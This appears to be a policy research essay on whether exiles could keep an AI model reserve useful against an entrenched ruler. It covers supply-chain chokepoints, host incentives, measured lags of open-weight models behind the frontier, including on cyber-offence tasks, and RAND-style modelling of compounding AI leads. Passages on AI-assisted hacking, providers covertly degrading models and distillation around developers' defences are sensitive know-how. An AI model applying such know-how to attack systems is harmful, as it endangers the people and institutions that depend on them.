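Even if the ruler's lead grew slowly, the exiles could use their reserve only as long as their hosts and suppliers let them. A data centre outside Warsaw would stand on Polish land, run on Polish electricity and contain chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese one made. Any of these hosts or suppliers might be able to stop it working, however good its model was. The argument for this concern draws on research on trade, sanctions and national AI strategy, none of which is about exiles.

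### Hubs and the governments that control them

The main idea comes from *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They treat the world economy as networks of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. They argue that these ties gather at a few hubs, whereas many scholars had expected globalisation to spread power around. For example, a bank gains most by joining the payment system that other banks already use. Each bank that joins makes the system more attractive to the next, and leaving is hard unless many others leave at the same time.

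European and American banks founded SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments, in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank owned. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for about 11,000 institutions. Its founders wanted efficiency, but they also created something governments could use for coercion.

A government with legal or physical control over a hub can cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect. Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

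The government also needs laws and agencies that allow it to give the orders. With SWIFT, the United States and its allies could both monitor other countries' use of the network and cut them off, provided the allies agreed among themselves. With the internet, the US government collected foreigners' data on a huge scale from American companies, but it lacked the legal power to make those companies cut other countries off. Several administrations also thought an open internet served American interests better. Farrell and Newman add that such limits can last because people at home fear the government will use new powers against them. An entrenched ruler could ignore those people, so he could probably use a hub more freely than the elected government before him.

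### Chips, cloud services and models

Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hubs are a few models and the cloud services that run them. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier systems, and the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models all come from the two countries.

Besides ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, the hardware depends on the few Korean and American firms that make the fast memory AI chips need, and on Nvidia, whose leading chips come with widely used software (*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, 2026). Buying from two chip designers might not protect exiles. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second designer helps little if both depend on the same factory, memory supplier or cloud company.

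Exiles who rent chips from a cloud company can be watched as well as cut off. The company knows who its customers are and when they use its machines, and it may be able to read what they ask a model. If it answers to the ruler, he could learn whom the exiles are in touch with at home, which would be worse for them than losing the service. Nishtha Gupta notes in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026) that Chinese law compels domestic firms to cooperate with the security services, and that American providers also answer to their home government. Opponents of an American ruler might still be safer with a Chinese company, since Beijing would have little reason to share what it learned with a rival.

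A supplier can also weaken a service without openly withdrawing it. Gupta describes a "soft kill switch", in which a provider slows a model's answers, makes them less accurate or substitutes an older version. Exiles might not notice, or might blame their own engineers. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argued that countries could end up with different versions of the same American systems.

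Gupta gives the example of a 2022 Ukrainian attack on Russian warships in Crimea, in which sea drones carrying explosives lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate it there, and Ukraine had no standing to compel him. Exiles trying to disable a ruler's machines with rented AI would have even less standing than a state at war.

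Owning the data centre removes some of this risk. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, concludes that national data centres mostly shift a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. About 70 percent of the national projects in the index have a foreign partner. Exiles would therefore depend on their host's foreign suppliers as well as on the host.

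A frontier company could not easily move abroad to help them. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* compares such a move to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing that it was moving to Canada. China has already acted outside its borders to keep control of AI technology. In January 2026, according to Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*, it blocked Meta's planned $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up of Chinese origin registered in Singapore, because the deal would have transferred technology and staff.

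Lukashenko controls none of these hubs, so the supplier problem mainly affects opponents of an American or Chinese ruler. Belarusian exiles would still have to worry that a government that controls a hub might help him. Washington has already traded sanctions relief for the release of prisoners, and it could in principle add limits on the exiles' AI to a later deal.

### Leicht's case against half-measures

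In *The Moonshot* (2026), Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asks what US allies should do if they may lose access to American AI systems. He wrote the essay in June, just after the order had cut them off. He argues that if the best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and allies can't rely on American ones, then a country without a frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one. In that case, he says, it must build its own however much it costs, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre".

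Leicht says that critics, himself included, accept the logic but dispute the premises. They argue that the market may develop so that a model slightly behind the best is good enough, that the United States may be reliable enough to make deals with, or that the present way of building AI may fail, so that others can catch up by a different route. Leicht thinks the evidence increasingly supports the worst case, though he still prefers cooperation with the United States while it remains possible.

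Exiles opposing an entrenched American government could not hope for a reliable United States. They would have to bet that an older model is good enough or that the technology changes direction. They could not build a frontier system themselves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht put the cost of a competitive allied project at roughly $500 billion over four years. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, reports that Leicht expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

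Reed asked why the allies could not settle for publishing an open model a few months behind the best American one. Leicht replied that a project that did all its own research but ran four months behind would cost almost as much as a frontier project and never have the best model to sell. A project that copied the leaders would need their models to remain available, and he doubts they will. He also expects Washington to object, because any dangerous capability would reach terrorists within months and American companies would lose their exclusive products just as quickly.

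An entrenched ruler would share those objections and would also object that his opponents could use the model. He could keep his best systems off the market. A host that planned to supply the exiles with a copy of last year's model might then have no recent model to copy.

The argument is weaker for exiles who only want their organisation to survive. Leicht himself told Axios in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese models, especially open ones, will be an attractive back-up for some applications.

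### What the host wants

A ruler can usually offer a host far more than the exiles can. Leicht expects the United States to try to break up any allied AI project by making separate offers to its members. He doubts anyone could count on Britain, for example, to refuse massive investment in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. A ruler in Washington could offer a host country the same in return for closing the exiles' data centre.

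Such bargains can reach well beyond AI. Leicht writes that the United States brought food safety standards into its technology negotiations with Britain. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of a framework for a giant AI campus. Sending a few dozen foreign engineers elsewhere would be a smaller concession for most governments.

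Suppose a friendly government in the exiles' country would be worth ten times as much to the host as the ruler's offer. On that basis alone, the host should keep the reserve only while it gives the exiles more than a one-in-ten chance of winning. If the ruler's economy is outgrowing everyone else's, he can raise his offer each year while the exiles' chances fall. The exiles could therefore lose their host well before their model became useless.

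The ruler can also threaten the host, which would have to consider that the exiles' data centre might make it a target. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

Other hosts might value the exiles so much that they use them for the host country's own projects. A government that had paid for scarce chips and skilled engineers would have good reason to use both for its own cyber defence or industry. It could keep renewing the exiles' visas and paying for their electricity while leaving their project only spare computing time.

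Some hosts would not want the exiles to win. A fight for control of a country with automated weapons could send refugees across the border, interrupt trade or grow into a wider war, and the host might prefer a neighbour whose ruler it already knows how to deal with. It might even want the exiles to be strong enough to worry that ruler but too weak to replace him. The exiles' reserve would still be useful for bargaining, but the ruler would keep making concessions to the host in return for restraining the exiles.

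A country that expected to be the ruler's next victim would be harder to buy off, but it would probably want the best chips for its own army. Even a willing host may have less freedom than it seems to. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI could narrow a country's choices in defence and politics while its formal sovereignty looks intact. If the host's ministries ran on the ruler's models, he could threaten to withdraw them.

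### How dependence limits the ruler

The ruler also depends on other countries. American chip designers and cloud companies rely on Asian factories and memory, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* calls the result "asymmetric interdependence, not complete autonomy". Farrell and Newman also expect that a government will drive others away if it uses its hubs too aggressively. After the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains, China began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Losing allies would weaken American control faster, because European countries control some hubs or could credibly build alternatives. Leading voices called the June 2026 cut-off an own goal that had pushed allies away, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

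Other countries could try to use this dependence deliberately. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, answers Leicht by proposing that they pool assets such as ASML, South Korean memory chips, and Canadian and Norwegian energy to bargain for access to American models. He concedes that ASML alone has given Europe almost no leverage and has attracted more American pressure, because Washington can retaliate over security, finance and trade. Leicht thinks no economic tie truly constrains the present American administration. A ruler who no longer faced elections could accept even larger losses, and if AI eventually let him replace ASML, the leverage would disappear. Until then, the coalition might well use its leverage to secure its own access to AI and not to help the exiles.

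Spreading the reserve over several countries should make it harder to shut down. If each of three hosts had a 50 percent chance of giving in, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would give in is 12.5 percent. The real figure would be higher, because the ruler could approach them one at a time, each host would find it easier to give in after another had, and all three might need spare parts from the same factory. Each host would also need enough chips to run the model on its own, so the exiles would have to pay for three working systems.

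The reserve would be safer with hosts that depend on different powers than with three close allies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends using AI from several countries as one hedge against instability. Opponents of an American ruler might similarly keep one system in Europe and another in a country closer to China, if they could accept the conditions that came with it.

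### Where the three views part

Those who hope a reserve would keep control open to challenge could agree on most of these facts with those who expect the ruler's lead to make it useless or a host to trade it away. They would still disagree about how fast the reserve ages and whether leads in AI compound. A model that stays useful for ten years gives exiles time to outlast an unfriendly host government, but if it is obsolete after a year, they need new supplies almost at once. Whether leads compound affects what the ruler can do to the exiles and how much he can afford to pay their host.

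They also differ on how much capability is enough to survive, bargain or retake a country. Much of the worry about suppliers would disappear if chips could run for years without their makers' consent and no single government could reach every copy of the weights. But the researchers and engineers might still end up working for the host, for a company or for themselves, which could leave an opposition with a working data centre and a good model abroad but nobody to run them on its behalf.

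## How fast preserved model weights fall behind

How quickly a reserve's models fall behind depends on whether anyone replaces them. If an opposition keeps a frozen copy of one model, that model's lag grows by a day every day. If the opposition instead downloads each better open-weight model as it comes out, the lag grows between releases and drops with each new one, so it stays roughly constant over the years.

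*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures that illustrate both. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. The earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer. An opposition that saved K3 and downloaded nothing else until K3.1 Pro appeared would have seen its lag grow to about six months and then fall to two.

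### How Epoch measures the lag

The most detailed measurements come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A benchmark is little use for comparing the best models once they solve nearly all of it, so Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores about 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

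For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The time since that date is the day's lag, and Epoch averages these lags over the whole period. Epoch reported an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average was four months, or 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

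"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates its index many times from resampled benchmark results. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If the open model's best estimate must be higher instead, the lag in 2026 rises from four months to six. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scores 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had been available since November. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Epoch compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

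Epoch also compared Chinese models with American ones and found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. That is longer than the three or four months one might expect, given that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference is probably due to Epoch's stricter rule here, which treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point. The comparison also leaves out American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which by Raschka's count was only 71 days behind at release. Exiles would do better to plan with the stricter figures, because they need to be sure that a model is as good as last winter's best.

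### Cyber tasks and cheaper hardware

An average over many benchmarks can hide differences between skills, and exiles would care more about some skills than others. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks.

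The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. In October 2026 Barry reported for Epoch, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the two results do not show that the gap has widened again.

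CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, also examined GLM-5.2. It found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The lag was about four months on cyber and six overall, whereas Epoch found a longer lag on cyber than overall. Because the two results conflict, neither is good evidence that open-weight models are especially good or bad at hacking.

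All these figures are for large models that need expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. Exiles who could not afford a data centre might therefore be about a year behind the frontier.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a trend line to the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe the projection, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When 3 December came, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was still three months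 behind.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that any single set of benchmarks is a poor way to compare models from different years, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Epoch's estimate of the overall lag has grown by a month, and AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has shrunk by two or three months. Both changes are small compared with the differences between methods, so the safest reading is that the lag has been a few months for about three years, with no clear trend.

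### What happens to a frozen copy

Suppose someone had stored a copy of GPT-4's weights, which OpenAI has not published, when the model was released in March 2023. Epoch gives GPT-4 a score of 126. The highest-scoring model in its May 2026 comparison, GPT-5.5 Pro, scores 159, so the copy was then 33 points behind. Epoch's September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives it 167, which puts the copy 41 points behind. That gap is about twice the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and five times the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier in early 2026.

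The stored copy would also be worse than models that anyone can download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, scores 141. A closed model stored abroad therefore stays better than the free alternatives for perhaps four to seven months, as long as developers keep publishing weights at the present pace. If they stopped, the closed copy would keep its advantage over the free models, but all of them would fall behind the frontier as fast as it advanced.

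### Why a constant lag can become a larger disadvantage

A renewed reserve stays a constant time behind the newest models, but the gap in capability grows, like the distance between the two cars on Kokotajlo's motorway ramp. Quantifying this gap requires a measure of what models can do that grows regularly.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. If the frontier's horizon doubles every d months, it is

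2^(L/d)

times as long as the horizon of a model with a lag of L months. The table gives this ratio for two renewed reserves and for a copy of the best model that nobody has updated for two years.

| Doubling time | Renewed, 4-month lag | Renewed, 7-month lag | Frozen for 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 | 64 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 | 4,096 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 | about 17 million |

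If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a ruler with frontier models could give his AI tasks twice as long as an opposition whose models are four months behind could. If AI began to speed up its own development and the doubling time fell to one month, the same four-month lag would make the ruler's tasks sixteen times as long as the opposition's. To keep them only twice as long, the opposition's suppliers would have to cut their lag to one month.

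A doubling time of four months is a reasonable guess for recent years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research applied METR's method to hacking tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also found open-weight models 5.7 months behind, or one doubling. Nobody has observed a doubling time of one month. The bottom row shows what the fastest forecasts would mean for a reserve. Its last number is too large to mean much because no task takes a person millions of years.

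In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It could put Mythos Preview only at "at least 16 hours", so it is now hard to use time horizons to measure how far an older copy is behind the strongest models. A correction in March 2026 also lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

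A ratio of 64 doesn't make the ruler 64 times as powerful, because the ratio matters less on short tasks. If the exiles want to check a program for flaws and a person could do it in an hour, a model with a horizon of three hours may do it about as well as one with a horizon of a week. The ratio matters most when the two sides compete at the same long task, such as breaking into a network that the other side's AI is defending.

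Exiles could make up for some of the lag by letting an older model work longer. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At Lyptus's doubling time, that improvement equals about ten months of progress. An older open-weight model might not gain as much from a larger budget. The ruler could also increase his budget, and his larger stock of chips would then add to the advantage of his better model.

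### What the published figures leave out

Published lags don't count unreleased models, which a ruler who controlled the leading laboratories could use. Raschka and Epoch both acknowledge that the true lag may therefore be longer. If the ruler's laboratories were three months ahead of their own public releases, a published lag of four months would mean a true lag of seven. If horizons doubled every four months, his AI's horizon would then be 3.4 times as long as the exiles' instead of twice as long.

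Epoch also reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Exiles might find that a model that looked four months behind does worse than that on their own problems. AISI's work probably has a smaller error in the other direction, underestimating open-weight models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

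### What keeps a reserve renewed

Open-weight developers have stayed close to the frontier partly through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. If the stronger model's reasoning is visible, the developer can train on that too. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, describes a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories made much of their recent progress this way, though several of them dispute it.

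Distillation works only if the follower can query the model. American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures. If a ruler kept his best models off the market, followers would have nothing new to distil.

Followers also learn from published research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months. At that rate, matching a year-old model takes about a third of the original compute. But a follower gets this saving only if it hears about the better algorithms or discovers them independently. A ruler could make his own laboratories' research secret, but not research in other countries.

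Exiles benefit from all this only if someone publishes the resulting weights, and most of the companies that publish strong ones are Chinese. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, China's government supports open-weight developers, partly through an $8 billion state fund, because it sees open models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the companies may not keep publishing, because open-weight models are expensive to develop and often have no clear way of paying for themselves. Meta has already switched from its open Llama models to a closed one. Moonshot and Alibaba have tightened the licences on their largest models, which would probably bother exiles less than it bothers companies. Developers are also waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, which matters more to exiles because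 each extra week adds a week to the reserve's lag.

Chinese developers also need chips. In the autumn of 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its next releases as a result. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if the defences against distillation slow Chinese laboratories further. If the frontier's horizon doubles every four months, a nine-month lag would make it almost five times as long as that of the best open-weight model.

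If releases stopped, a renewed reserve would become a frozen one that started a few months behind. With a four-month lag and a four-month doubling time, the ratio would be 2 on the day of the last release, 16 a year later and 128 after two years.

Whether an entrenched ruler could stop the releases depends on which country he rules. A Chinese ruler could order Chinese developers to stop publishing their models. His opponents would then have to rely on models from elsewhere, and by Raschka's count the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. An American ruler couldn't give Chinese developers that order, though he would control the models they are said to distil and many of the chips they train on. Lukashenko couldn't stop either country's releases, so Belarusian exiles could keep adding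 new models to their reserve as long as they had chips to run them.

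## When a lead in AI grows and when it shrinks

Open-weight releases have kept the best downloadable models within a few months of the frontier. A ruler could still pull ahead by using AI in more of his economy, or by spending the income it brings on more chips. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models how these advantages reinforce one another. The title refers to a lead that keeps widening through its own effects until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Davidson argues that as growth accelerates, a larger economy pulls away unless others copy it fast enough. RAND's model quantifies this copying, so it can show when a lead would shrink. The model covers competition between national economies or blocs of them and does not include exiles.

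### Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware

Sytsma compares how good each side's AI is (technology), how much work that AI does (deployment), and how much AI each side's chips, data centres and power supply can run (hardware). He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. A gap of 0 means they are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

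Call these gaps T, D and H, and the gap in income per head Y. Once any outside advantages have faded, the gaps change each year by these amounts:

Technology: t × T + β × D

Deployment: ρ × T + d × D

Hardware: μ × Y + h × H

The rates t, d and h describe how each gap changes on its own. If t is negative, the follower catches up by copying and by its own research, and at −0.14 half of the technology gap disappears in five years. If t is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so the gap widens. The other three numbers link the gaps to each other. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it more (β), better AI gets used more (ρ), and extra income buys more hardware (μ).

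These formulas hold while the leader has enough hardware. When D exceeds H, the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so H replaces D in the technology formula. An extra term, −τ × (D − H), also pushes deployment back towards what the hardware allows.

The table gives the range that Sytsma allows for each number, with the values he uses in an example he calls the "stable gap".

| Symbol | What it measures | Range | Stable gap |
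|---|---|---|---|
| t | Technology gap's effect on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.15 |
| d | Deployment gap's effect on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.15 |
| h | Hardware gap's effect on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.15 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| ρ | Better AI leading to more use | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| μ | Income spent on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
| τ | Strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 |

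The range for d is based on smartphones, which took about four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users, and the range for h is based on how long companies take to build chip factories and data centres. No comparable evidence exists for β and ρ, so Sytsma lets them vary from no effect to a very strong one. The top of the range for t comes from a rough calculation. It starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. It then assumes that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the speed-up is unavailable to the follower.

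### The stable gap, worked through

While hardware is plentiful, a lead shrinks only if t + d is negative and t × d is larger than β × ρ. In the stable-gap example, t + d is −0.30, but the lead grows because t × d is 0.0225, which is smaller than the β × ρ of 0.08. The logarithmic gap eventually doubles about every five years, which would turn a twofold technology lead into a fourfold and then a sixteenfold lead.

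This can't last, because deployment grows faster than hardware and runs into the hardware limit. If deployment has reached that limit and both sides add chips at the same rate, so that the hardware gap stays fixed, the technology gap changes by −0.15 × T + 0.2 × H each year. It stops changing when T is a third larger than H. A leader with twice the follower's hardware would end up with AI about two and a half times as good.

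A real leader would probably spend some of its extra income on widening the hardware gap. For the lead to shrink in that case, t + h + μ must be negative and t × (h + μ) must be larger than β × μ, according to the appendix to Sytsma's report. In the example, the sum is −0.25 and the two products are 0.015 and 0.010, so the lead shrinks, though only just. The gap halves about every 32 years, so a leader that starts at four times the follower's level would still be at about twice the follower's level three decades later.

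A small increase in μ, from 0.05 to anything above about 0.064, would reverse the result, and the lead would grow despite the hardware limit. On Sytsma's scale, this roughly means raising annual spending on AI infrastructure from 5 percent of national income to 6.4 percent. An entrenched ruler could order that increase without worrying about voters who would rather have the money.

### What the simulations found

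Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from his ranges. In each, the leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widen all three gaps, and then these advantages fade. A 24-month head start is therefore different from having models 24 months ahead. At the top of his range, a 24-month head start adds about a sevenfold lead in each area before the gaps begin to affect one another.

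In half of the simulations, investment responds at once when a side becomes more productive (fast capital). In the rest, it takes years of saving to build the machines and buildings that go with better AI (slow capital). The table shows the outcomes after 20 years.

| Head start | Capital | Lead shrinks | Lead grows, under 100-fold | 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
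| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About half of all runs end with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's. A longer head start makes this outcome more common but hardly affects how often leads shrink, because whether a lead shrinks depends on the feedback between the gaps, not on their size. Many of the growing leads are modest. In the runs that stay below 100-fold, the leader's income is on average only 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years.

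Of the 2,024 runs that reach 100-fold, 1,942 have a positive t, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. These runs take about ten years on average. In 80 others, the leader reaches 100-fold more slowly by spending its income on hardware. Only two depend on deployment and learning alone, since leads of that kind usually run into the hardware limit.

The share with a positive t is high partly because of the range he chose. Since t is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, about five-eighths of all runs should have a positive t. On that basis, about 78 percent of the runs with a positive t reach 100-fold, compared with about 5 percent of the others.

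The ranges for β and ρ also make growing leads more likely. Even if the technology and deployment gaps close as fast as Sytsma allows, about 65 percent of the possible draws of β and ρ would make a lead grow while hardware is plentiful. He says his results are not forecasts, and the overall share of 100-fold gaps should not be read as a probability. The difference between 78 and 5 percent is more useful because it shows how much the results depend on whether better AI lets the leader improve its AI faster than others can copy it.

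### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI research is to this point. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep getting faster without more researchers or chips. For this to happen, better AI must make research more productive, the research must produce better algorithms, and those algorithms must produce better AI. Progress accelerates if each round brings a larger proportional improvement than the one before.

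Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so one analysis assumes that 1 percent more effort eventually makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient. It also estimates that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From these figures, it calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

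Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By April 2026, Anthropic's own staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

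The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate in the paper has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year instead of three times. If everything else stayed the same, that would lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, and 9 percent would be enough to pass it. But technical workers in a survey the paper also cites reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over the same 16 points would be about 4 percent per point, which is below the lower threshold. The evidence up to September 2026 therefore leans against a self-sustaining acceleration but doesn't rule one out.

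Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026, lends some support to the same view. Anthropic judges that the model is not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and does not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, and it covers only one model.

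The feedback is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect each further point of capability to add more to research than the last. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They also point out that the feedback can run through money, since better AI earns a company more revenue, which buys more chips. A ruler could also spend tax revenue on chips.

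Their threshold is closely related to t in RAND's model. Suppose two sides have equal numbers of researchers and chips, and neither copies the other. Above the threshold, the side with better AI also improves faster, so t is positive. Below it, the leader runs into harder problems first, and the follower gains on it. Copying lowers t in both cases. If AI research is still below the threshold, the 5 percent of runs that reached 100-fold without a positive t are the better guide to what a lead would do now, though that may soon change because the feedback is getting stronger.

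An acceleration could also stop early. Some software has little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. New algorithms may also bring large gains only when developers train bigger models, in which case a shortage of chips would limit those gains. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI might improve in spurts.

They also think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to accelerate at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than at all tasks. The income gaps in RAND's simulations would then be much smaller. This would be less of a relief to exiles than to a rival country, because the results of much hacking are also easy to check. A ruler's AI could become far better at breaking into exiles' systems while his economy grew at an ordinary rate.

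### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma also tests whether a follower could stop a 100-fold gap from forming. He takes the runs that reached 100-fold, goes back to the point where the leader's income was five times the follower's, and introduces one of two policies. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the supplies the leader needs to build more data centres. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy keeps the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

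| Policy | Strength | Runs with a positive t | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where the policies fail, they gain little time against a leader with a positive t. Strong denial delays the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years in those runs and by almost seven years in the others. The right-hand column covers only about eighty runs, so its percentages are imprecise, but the difference between the two columns is large.

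The policies do poorly against a positive t partly because of how Sytsma defines them. Even strong denial lowers t by only 0.06, while t can be as high as 0.5 in these runs, so t stays positive in most of them. Harsher controls might do better if countries could agree on and enforce them.

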